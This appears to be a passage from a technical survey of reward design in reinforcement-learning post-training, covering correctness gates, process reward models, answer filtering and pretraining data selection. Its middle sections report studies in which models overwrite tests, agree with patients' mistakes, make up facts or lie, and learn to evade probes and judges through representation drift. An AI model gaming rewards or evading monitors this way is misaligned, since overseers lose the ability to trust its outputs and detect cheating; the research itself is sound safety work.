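Throughout training, a gate can prevent the reward for good-looking steps from offsetting a wrong answer, so there is no schedule to tune. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes using a gate on a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching for information. The measure of correctness was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the words in the agent's answer with those in the right answer.

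At first, Verma added a behaviour score to F1. The score rewarded basing the answer on retrieved passages and penalised excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

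The solution was to multiply the behaviour score by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behaviour score

The gate is F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. It is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. A wrong answer now receives no reward for tidy searching. For a right answer with a behaviour score of 0.4, the total reward is 1 + 0.73 × 0.4 = 1.29.

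Verma prefers this to a hard gate partly because answers that are nearly right still get some credit for good behaviour. Verma also says it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weaker reason, since this kind of training never differentiates the reward.

The agent did worse without the gate. But this is a practitioner's account, and some of the measurements are unreliable. Two evaluations of the best checkpoint, each with 500 samples, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the drop Verma attributes to reward hacking.

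Verma also warns that the gate can fail on hard tasks. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate almost never opens, and the agent gets no guidance. Verma suggests training on examples of good solutions first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends gating only some rewards. Penalties for malformed or unsafe actions should always apply. Credit for progress should depend on a program confirming a real change, such as a field now containing the right value. Only credit for efficiency and similar qualities should wait for success or confirmed progress.

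VeriGate uses the opposite gate. It trains on correctness alone when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a process reward model to compare the answers when all of them are wrong. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a step gets more credit if good reasoning follows it. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, their credits are 1.7, 0.8 and 0.1. VeriGate then standardizes the credits across the group.

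The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on six maths benchmarks after different kinds of training.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores only | 10.0% |
| Correctness, or the product of the step scores if all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate: correctness, or step credits if all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

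Limiting when the step scores applied made more difference than changing how they were converted into credit. The gain was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, where VeriGate averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for correctness alone.

VeriGate has two weaknesses. The first is that the process reward model alone sets the direction of training when all the answers are wrong. This happens mostly on hard problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the model's scores match correctness much less well on harder problem sets. The second is that the credits are sums, so a policy could raise them by adding extra acceptable steps.

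The two gates open in opposite cases, but both are meant to stop a wrong answer with good steps from ranking above a right one. Verma's gate gives a wrong answer no credit for its behaviour, and VeriGate compares wrong answers only with one another.

### Choosing which answers to train on

Ye and colleagues use the step scores only for selection. Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), generates more answers than it needs and drops those where the two judges disagree most. In one of their settings, it works like this:

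1. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem.
2. The checker divides them into right and wrong.
3. A process reward model scores every step. PROF averages each answer's step scores and applies a penalty if the answer has only one step or too many.
4. PROF decides how many answers to keep from each side. It keeps eight in total, split as evenly as possible.
5. It keeps the right answers with the highest average scores. It picks the wrong answers either at random or by taking those with the lowest scores.
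6. The policy trains on these eight answers, with the usual rewards for right and wrong.

If 11 of the 16 answers are right, PROF keeps four right and four wrong. The step scores never become part of the reward, so a sound answer with an unfairly low score is only left out of training, as with screening. Padding a solution can help it get selected but can't raise its reward.

The evidence for filtering comes from a sample of 2,000 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude, acting as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct answers. When PROF dropped the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores, it removed 65.88% of the ones with flawed reasoning.

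Dropping half the answers at random would remove about 50% of the flawed ones, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Out of 1,000 right answers, about 263 would be flawed and 737 sound. PROF would drop about 173 of the flawed answers and 327 of the sound ones. This would reduce the flawed share from 26% to about 18%, but it would also discard 44% of the sound answers. If the designer penalized the answers in the bottom half instead of dropping them, training would discourage nearly twice as many sound answers as flawed ones. A judge this weak is usable for selection because wrongly rejecting a sound answer wastes only computing time.

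The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Step scores added | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, wrong answers picked at random | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, wrong answers picked by score | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Most of the benefit came from filtering the correct answers. Filtering both correct and wrong answers at random was only slightly better than training on correctness alone, so the step scores contributed to the gain. Ranking correct and wrong answers together was the worst version of PROF, probably because wrong answers often contain many sound steps. Using the scores to pick wrong answers hurt performance on Llama, perhaps because the process reward model was trained on Qwen's solutions.

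A weaker process reward model did almost as well on the 7-billion-parameter model, with averages of 51.0% and 50.5% for the two versions of PROF. PROF's effect on reasoning was small. Claude found flaws in 6% of correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained on correctness only.

PROF has little effect when right answers are rare. If only three of the 16 answers are right, it keeps all three, however poor their reasoning. These are also the cases where a lucky answer gets the largest advantage.

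### Letting the check set the sign and a teacher the size

Selection can remove a flawed answer, but every token (a word or part of a word) in a kept answer still gets the same advantage. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), vary the credit within each answer. Their detailed judge is the policy itself, with the correct answer added to its prompt. This "teacher" only computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in the policy's answer.

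In earlier methods, the policy learned to imitate a teacher of this kind. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, and that the policy started to mention a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. They prove that training can't eliminate the whole gap between policy and teacher, because the teacher's probabilities depend on information the policy doesn't have. Trying to reduce the remaining gap pushes the policy to guess at that information.

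Their alternative uses the teacher only to adjust how much credit each token gets:

1. The checker marks each answer, and the usual formula gives the whole answer an advantage A.
2. For each token, the method computes the ratio P_T / P_S, where P_T is the token's probability with the correct answer in the prompt and P_S is its probability without it.
3. If A is positive, the token's weight w is this ratio. If A is negative, w is the inverse, P_S / P_T.
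4. The method limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that no token gets too much or too little credit.
5. The token's advantage is A × [(1 − λ) + λ × w], where λ sets the strength of the teacher's influence.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.4 without the correct answer and 0.5 with it. In a right answer, the ratio of 1.25 is capped at 1.2. With λ at 0.5, the token's advantage is A × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 1.1A, so the update reinforces it a little more than usual. In a wrong answer, w is 0.8 and the token's advantage is 0.9A, so the update discourages it a little less than usual. The factor multiplying A is always positive, so the teacher can't reverse the sign that the checker gave the token.

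In Yang and colleagues' experiments, λ started at 0.5 and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The teacher could therefore change a token's credit by at most 10%, and after step 50 it had no influence at all. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that works with text and images, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49% |
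| Correctness only | 53.86% |
| Imitating the teacher | 52.49% |
| Correctness plus imitation, added together | 52.91% |
| Self-Distilled RLVR | 56.18% |

This is a large gain for such a small adjustment. *H²SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on logic puzzles and maths and found no gain. The method averaged 35.78% on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, compared with 36.60% for training on correctness alone, and 25.12% compared with 27.21% on Qwen3-14B. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the tasks had no images, and the teacher's prompt contained a hint, written by a stronger model, that gave key reasoning steps as well as the answer.

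### The case for letting the teacher change direction

Cai and colleagues argue that scaling the advantages helps too little after a failure. It can penalize one token more than another, but it can't show the policy what to write instead. And when every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages are all zero, so scaling them has no effect.

The method, H²SD, treats right and wrong answers differently. After a right answer, the teacher only scales the updates, as in Self-Distilled RLVR, but the teacher's prompt contains the policy's own answer and an instruction to rephrase it. After a wrong answer, the policy learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that has the hint, so the teacher sets the direction of the updates.

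Across the four kinds of task, H²SD averaged 50.14% on the larger model and 36.51% on the smaller one, 13.5 and 9.3 points above training on correctness alone. Almost all the gain came from puzzles. On Arrow Maze, where the untrained Qwen3-14B solved nothing, training on correctness alone reached 0.8% and H²SD reached 22.0%. On maths, where both models already did well, H²SD gained less than one point over training on correctness alone.

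Letting the teacher set the direction after failures isn't enough. SRPO, an earlier method that also does this, was given the same hints in these experiments, but on both models it scored lower on average than training on correctness alone. The teacher's role after a right answer and the way the policy learns from a wrong one also seem to matter.

A right answer can also contain a step that the policy shouldn't repeat. Scaling the advantage can only reinforce that step less, while *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) lets a teacher, a separate and stronger model, make the step's advantage negative. For each token, the method measures how much more the teacher favours it than the policy does, compared with the alternatives the policy might have chosen. It then subtracts the answer's average from these values, so that they sum to zero, and adds the results to the checker's advantage.

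Suppose a right answer has an advantage of +1, and its three tokens have teacher values of +0.5, +1.0 and −1.5. Adding each value to the answer's advantage gives token advantages of 1.5, 2.0 and −0.5. Their mean is still +1, but training now discourages the last token.

Chen and Pang trained two small Qwen3 models with two reinforcement learning algorithms, running each setting three times. Adding the teacher's values improved the average result in all 24 comparisons across three maths benchmarks and two measures of success. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.6 points. The values are bounded and shrink as the policy becomes more like the teacher, which limits the damage a poor teacher can do. These results are good evidence that the checker doesn't have to set the sign of every token, at least when the teacher is considerably better than the policy.

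Keeping every token's sign also doesn't guarantee that an update makes a right answer more likely, because the update is the sum of the changes from all the tokens, and those changes can conflict. Suppose a model has a single parameter and the right answer has two tokens. Reinforcing one token would raise the parameter by 10 units, and reinforcing the other would lower it by 9. With equal weights of 1, the parameter rises by 1. With weights of 0.9 and 1.1, well within the limits above, it changes by 9 − 9.9 = −0.9, so the update makes the right answer less likely even though both weights are positive.

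This proves that scaling each token's contribution by a positive factor can change the direction of the whole update. A complete reversal is much less likely in a real model, where the changes from different tokens rarely cancel so exactly. But a claim that the checker alone determines the direction of training is true only of each token's contribution.

### How a change in size becomes a change in direction

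Reversals are much more common when a designer adjusts the rewards before computing the advantages. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, studied this in methods that reward short responses. The preference for brevity is meant to affect how strongly training reinforces a good response, without making a bad response look good.

In a group, though, a bonus for one response has the same effect as overrating it. When the quality scores are close, even a small bonus can reverse the direction of some updates. Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, and the last gets a bonus of 0.08 for being short. The mean rises from 0.59 to 0.61, so training now reinforces the worst response most strongly and discourages the second best, whose reward hasn't changed. In general, training switches from reinforcing a response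 with no bonus to discouraging it if the response beat the original mean by less than the average bonus in the group.

If the quality scores had been 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same bonus would have raised the mean from 0.50 to 0.52 without changing the sign of any advantage. Weng and colleagues tested this difference by applying an existing length-control method, GR³, to stored groups of responses. They used graded scores from three judges, then converted the same scores to 1 or 0 in four ways. On average, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages with graded scores and 0.30% with binary ones. The graded figure ranged from 5.08% for a reward model to 18.56% for a judge using rubrics. These were recalculations on stored responses, so they don't show how often reversals would occur if a policy trained on binary rewards from the start.

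The same arithmetic applies to step scores. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a binary check separates the two widely, so a small added step score rarely flips the sign of an advantage. If every answer gets the same result, the step score determines every sign, however small its weight, and standardizing magnifies the differences. A designer who wants the check to remain decisive should compute advantages from it first, then adjust them with the step scores.

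Weng and colleagues' own method, QGLAS, does this for length. It computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a limited bonus only to shorter responses that already have a positive advantage. The bonus is larger the closer those responses are in quality. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS cut response length by 32.4% and kept all of the quality gained from training, while GR³ cut length by 32.9% and kept 75.5% of the gain.

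Sign reversals explain part of that difference. When Weng and colleagues trained with GR³ but set every reversed advantage to zero, the share of the gain it kept rose to 86.8%. Restoring the original advantages instead raised the share to only 80.0%. The size of the adjustment also mattered. A version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus strength never reversed a sign, but it kept only 82.0% of the gain and produced slightly less shortening.

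## Acting on a misbehaviour detector during training

A misbehaviour detector looks for cheating, whereas the judges in the last section scored how good a response was. The designer has to decide what to do with the responses it flags. A proportional penalty subtracts more from a response's reward the higher the detector's score. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that scores above a threshold. Screening drops the flagged response from the update instead of penalising it.

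The table shows the advantages each option would give to four answers to one coding problem. The rewards come from Wong and colleagues' coding task, where overwriting the tests earns the same 3.5 as a correct answer and an honest failure earns 0.5. The maximum penalty is 3.0 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Answer | Reward before any penalty | Detector's score | No detector | Proportional penalty | Thresholded penalty | Screening |
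|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest and right | 3.5 | 0.1 | +1 | +1.59 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| B: honest but wrong | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.04 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| C: cheat | 3.5 | 0.8 | +1 | +0.05 | −0.58 | Dropped |
| D: honest but wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

The policy can learn the most about the detector from the proportional penalty. B and D are equally wrong, but training discourages B more because its detector score is higher. If all four answers had been honest and wrong, differences in the detector's score would have determined every advantage.

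With a thresholded penalty, the policy can learn only which side of the threshold a response fell on. Screening never compares a flagged response with an unflagged one, so the policy gets no reward for moving across the threshold. But cheats that the detector already misses keep their full reward of 3.5, so the update still reinforces them.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues tested these options on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using three tasks with a loophole in each.

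| Task | Reward | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agreeing with the patient's mistaken guess |
| Biographies | Points for accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Making up facts |

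Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in all ten coding runs. In the biography task, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%.

The experiments used two kinds of detector. One was a probe on the policy's internals, trained on examples of similar misconduct from unrelated datasets. The other was an AI judge, usually Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described cheating in general but didn't mention the loophole. On a test set of coding answers, the probe caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged 9.6% of honest answers. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

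With a thresholded penalty of 3.0, the policy still learned to cheat in most coding runs, whether the detector was the judge or the probe. Training made the policy slightly better at coding with the judge and slightly worse with the probe. Both results were far below what the policy achieved when the researchers closed the loophole.

Probes have an extra weakness because training changes the internals they read. To measure this effect, Wong and colleagues score the same response twice, once with the trained model's internals and once with the original model's. They call the difference representation drift, and it is negative when the trained model's internals give the lower score. In the coding runs, drift appeared only after cheating had become common. Before that, the policy had settled on cheats that the probe already missed.

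### When cheating pays despite a penalty

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate the effect of a detector's accuracy from that of weaknesses the policy can exploit. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real ones of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving coding ability. Random errors have no pattern for the policy to exploit.

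With the 90%-accurate detector, cheating also paid less than trying. A cheat earns 3.5 and has a 90% chance of a 3.0 penalty. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and has about a 35% chance of earning another 3.0, which was the average rate of correct answers when cheating usually took off. It also has a 10% chance of being wrongly penalized:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

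If the detector caught less than 75% of cheats, the average reward for cheating would be more than 1.25. This calculation works for a simulated detector because its error rates never change. A real detector can get worse as the policy adapts. In three runs with the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%.

The same calculation suggests that a 70%-accurate detector should fail, since cheating would earn 1.4 and honest attempts 0.65. Such a detector still did as well as the real ones, which shows that the real ones gave poor protection.

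The averages also hide a problem, because training compares answers to the same question. On a problem the policy can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and a cheat still earns 0.8. For honest failure to pay better than cheating, the penalty has to satisfy:

penalty × J > reward gained by cheating

J is Youden's J, which here is the share of cheats caught minus the share of honest answers wrongly flagged. With a gain of 3.0, the penalty must be above 3.75 for the 90%-accurate detector, where J is 0.8. With the error rates from the coding test set, it must be above about 4.7 for the judge and 7.2 for the probe. The penalty of 3.0 was too small for all three detectors, even before the policy adapted.

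Easier problems reduce cheating because honest attempts earn more reward. Wong and colleagues swapped the usual training set, on which the model initially got 20% of answers correct, for one on which it initially got 49%. Without any detector, the model learned to cheat in 60% of runs instead of 100%, and cheating took off about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented cheating in some runs, not just delayed it.

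### How strong the detector's signal should be

A larger penalty makes cheating less profitable, but it also increases the share of the reward that depends on the detector. Wong and colleagues measure this with monitor reward dominance, which they average over the first 20 updates, before cheating starts:

monitor reward dominance = average of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for passing the tests|)

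Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems, so the other rewards average 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the detector flags 10% of answers and the penalty is 3.0, the average penalty is 0.3 and the dominance is about 0.27. Doubling the penalty doubles the dominance to about 0.55.

They varied the strength of the signal in three ways:

| What they varied | Weak signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
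| Structure | Screening | Thresholded penalty | Proportional penalty |
| Weight (size of the penalty) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Recall (share of cheats the probe caught) | 13% | 51% | 88% |

The recall figures come from the coding test set. At the threshold that caught 88% of cheats, the probe also wrongly flagged about 40% of honest answers. The researchers had set that threshold to flag only 10% of the honest examples in the probe's own validation data.

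Stronger signals prevented more cheating. The correlation between dominance and the share of failed runs was −0.65, counting a run as failed if the policy either learned to cheat or degenerated into mostly wrong answers. Light or infrequent penalties had no effect, and the policy learned to cheat despite them.

Stronger signals also tended to come with more adaptation to the probe. Probe scores for the same text tended to fall further when the penalty dominated the reward, though the correlation between dominance and this representation drift was weak (−0.24). This result covers only probes, because the judges' dominance never rose above 0.15, which left too little variation to study.

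Screening completely stopped representation drift, as the earlier table would suggest, because the policy gains nothing by lowering a flagged response's score. In some of these runs, the policy still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

The worst results came from a proportional penalty with double weight. In 40% of those runs, the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and produced only wrong answers that got low detector scores. At that weight, the average penalty was close to the whole reward for a correct answer, so the policy could gain more from lowering its detector score than from writing working code. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs degenerated this way, all of them on coding.

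In one run, a sensitive probe became much worse at detecting cheating, even though the run looked like a complete success because the policy never learned to cheat. On a stored set of cheats from other runs, the share the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. If the policy had started to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of it. Nothing in the outputs showed this decline. The probe flagged about 60% of the policy's answers at the start, all of them honest, and almost none by the end, which could have passed for an improvement in accuracy. A designer who uses a probe to penalize the policy therefore needs to track drift as well as cheating.

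### Why screening can fail with perfect labels

Wong and colleagues also screened with the true labels, which removed every cheating answer from training, but the model still learned to cheat in four of the ten runs.

This happened because an answer counted as a cheat only if it successfully overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward. Failed attempts to overwrite the tests stayed in too. The habit of overwriting tests spread through these answers, and screening never discouraged it because dropping an answer carries no penalty. A detector that flags related behaviour as well as cheats might do better than one that matches the definition exactly, which is one reason Wong and colleagues pair screening with a low threshold.

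*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* found a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test each and a prompt encouraging it to pass the tests by any means. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model on these examples. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. About half of the training examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and the model may have learned to think about them more. The same examples reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, so the effect probably depends on how often the model cheats before training.

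### Better settings on the other two tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge for the penalties and now used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

| Task | Detector | Change in cheating with the original settings | Change with the improved settings |
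|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | None | −86.2 points |

The changes are relative to training without a detector. In medical chat, both improved versions reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this at a threshold that caught 75% of cheats and wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers on a test set. Screening out that many honest answers lowered performance by only 1.2 points, whereas penalizing them would probably have done a lot of damage.

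The biography probe did much worse. It caught 68% of false biographies in testing, but only about 30% of those the policy wrote after it began to cheat. The improved judge prevented cheating in the biographies, but Wikipedia supported only 32% of the policy's claims, compared with 49% when the researchers trained the policy without the loophole.

A more capable judge can help even when its test accuracy is no higher. On the coding test set, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy, 85.2% and 85.7%. The policy solved 19.4% of problems after training against GLM 5.1, but only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved results with Qwen but made them worse with GLM.

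### How the conclusions changed

The first round of the coding experiment, in December 2025, was more encouraging. It had three runs per setting, each half as long as in the later round. A probe with a thresholded penalty prevented cheating in all three runs and did better than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, the reverse of the later result. Screening with perfect labels also worked, with cheating at 0.9% after training. Penalties generally prevented cheating better than screening did, but screening harmed coding ability slightly less.

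The probe's training data probably explains the first difference. The December probe had learned from examples of cheating on the same kind of coding problem. When Wong and colleagues returned to a probe of this kind in the November 2026 paper, it suppressed cheating again. There was no drift in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its examples. With new seeds, the drift was as large as with the ordinary probe, although cheating stayed low.

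Chance could explain much of the difference in the screening result. If 40% of runs fail, three runs in a row will all succeed about 22% of the time.

The claims have also become more modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two tasks, reported that the best methods matched training without a loophole and caused no significant rise in cheating. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Wong and colleagues reported that better detectors cut cheating from 70–100% to 0% on the medical and biography tasks. In the November abstract, they report only that some methods reduced cheating to its level before training. The paper concludes that no method eliminated cheating without affecting performance, though the improved medical judge came close.

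All these results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers planted and could label exactly. Other models may behave differently. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave eight models an arithmetic task in which the models could tamper with the tests. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, provides some evidence from a larger project, in which the team trained coding agents on real software bugs. The team monitored each agent's whole sequence of actions for shortcuts and filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. On three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures reflect both changes, so they don't show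 how much of the improvement came from the monitoring.

The Qwen team also checked which shortcuts raised the solve rate. Agents solved 60.0% of tasks overall, but 72.3% when they found an existing solution and only 41.5% when they tampered with the test system. Tampering may have done badly because the test system had already been hardened. A designer can use a comparison like this to decide where a detector matters most, since the reward will mainly reinforce shortcuts that work.

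### Lie detectors in preference learning

A detector can also influence training indirectly, through the preferences a reward model learns from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie. They assumed ordinary reviewers prefer a lie they don't notice to the truth, so a lie detector sends suspicious answers to an expert. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They used a formula instead of human reviewers to turn these values into preferences.

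They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with the group-relative method, using a reward model as the judge. Separately, they trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't generate any of its own during training.

With the group-relative method, when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the policy's answers were lies. The detector's misses weren't random, and the policy learned to tell the kinds of lie that got through. If the detector had caught a random share r of lies, the average reward for a lie would have been 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r, which is less than the reward of 1 for a truthful answer whenever r is above a third.

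| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative | 57% | 93% |
| Group-relative | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO kept lies below 25% of answers when the detector was of realistic quality. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the policy being unable to try out its own answers, which gives it much less chance to discover which lies succeed. However, DPO usually produces less capable models.

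A penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a very weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in this way only if it catches more than 90% of lies, and combining it with a strong drift penalty and a second detector that is not used for labelling. They doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, whose developers now tend to use weak ones.

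### Using the detector only to reject finished models

The designer can also leave the detector out of training and use it to decide whether to keep the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this with an invented example. Suppose a developer has many training methods, and 10% of them produce a model with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of these models and 10% of the others.

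Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 good ones would pass the test, and so would 9 of the 90 bad ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, the bad models may learn to pass it, in which case a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being good.

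The benefit of screening models with a detector depends on having some training methods that produce good models and a detector that can tell good models from bad ones. If 1% of methods work and good models are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, screening raises the chance that a model is good from 1% to only about 2%. A developer who keeps adjusting the methods after each failure will also fit them to the detector, though more slowly than training against it would.

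A detector kept back for this purpose also has to differ from any used in training. In the three coding runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, Wong and colleagues had three other judges, not used in training, assess the same answers. Those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

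## Filtering or weighting training data and labels

Developers also use classifiers to choose what a model learns from. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages. If a classifier has scored every document for quality, the developer can use the scores in four ways, which the table applies to two documents.

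| Option | Document scoring 0.9 | Document scoring 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at 0.5 | Stays | Goes |
| Sample by score | 90% chance of staying | 30% chance of staying |
| Weight the loss | Counts 0.9 times | Counts 0.3 times |
| Label (conditional training) | Stays, with the label "good" | Stays, with the label "bad" |

Halving a document's weight in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) has about the same average effect as halving its chance of selection, but sampling saves the computing time that the omitted documents would take. With labels, the model learns from every document. The developer later starts each new text with the "good" label so that the model writes the kind of text that followed this label in training.

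### GPT-3's random threshold

The developers of GPT-3 built some chance into their filter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes a classifier that learned to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. For each web page, a program drew a random number and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values. A setting called α controls how strict the filter is:

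chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)^α

GPT-3's developers set α to 9, which gave a page scoring 0.9 a 42% chance of staying, a page scoring 0.5 a 2.6% chance, and a page scoring 0 a 0.2% chance. They wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the curated text, and found that the method improved the model's predictions on several other kinds of text. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, used the same method with α set to 3. This kept 24% of its web pages, while a setting of 9 would have kept 6%.

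"Quality" here means resemblance to the curated text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the classifier and found that it could tell the curated collections from a random sample of the web with 91.7% accuracy. A good page in a style that's rare in those collections would get a low score.

### Filters, weights and labels compared

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared filtering, weighting and labelling directly. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automated judge scored every sentence or line of code.

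The filter dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the others to keep the number of tokens the same. Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" label before every sentence or line. Reward-weighted training multiplied the loss on each sentence or line by e^(R/β), where R is its score and β controls how much the score matters.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method for avoiding unwanted text, but on two of the three goals it reduced general ability more than any other method. But on a test of writing working code, filtering could match ordinary training, while conditional training scored lower.

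Reward-weighted training reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the model much less capable. One likely reason is that a model still learns to imitate text with a low weight. Suppose a sentence's weight is e^(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β is 1. A sentence with a 90% probability of being toxic then gets a weight of e^−0.9, or 0.41, compared with 1 for a harmless one. A smaller β would shrink the weight but make the method act much like a filter.

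The same judges scored the training data and the finished models' outputs, so any toxicity that the classifier consistently misses won't show up in the results. The comparison is also confounded by unit size, because the filter removed whole documents while the labels applied to single sentences or lines. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked much better at this finer level, so some of conditional training's advantage may come from the smaller units.

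### Taking the top-rated documents or sampling

Weights may be more useful than filters when a developer wants a more capable model, rather than one that avoids a certain kind of text. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria and trained a small model to turn the comparisons into ratings. They rated a collection of 260 billion tokens, used different methods to select 30 billion tokens at a time, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

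One method took the top-rated documents. The other sampled documents with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the rating and τ controls the randomness. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches taking the top documents, and a very large τ makes the selection nearly uniform. With τ at 2, a document rated two standard deviations above average was about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as an average one.

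The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better).

| Criterion | Accuracy, top-rated | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity, top-rated | Perplexity, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% | 11.54 | 8.93 |
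| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% | 10.53 | 8.90 |
| None (random selection) | 44.9% | | 8.96 | |

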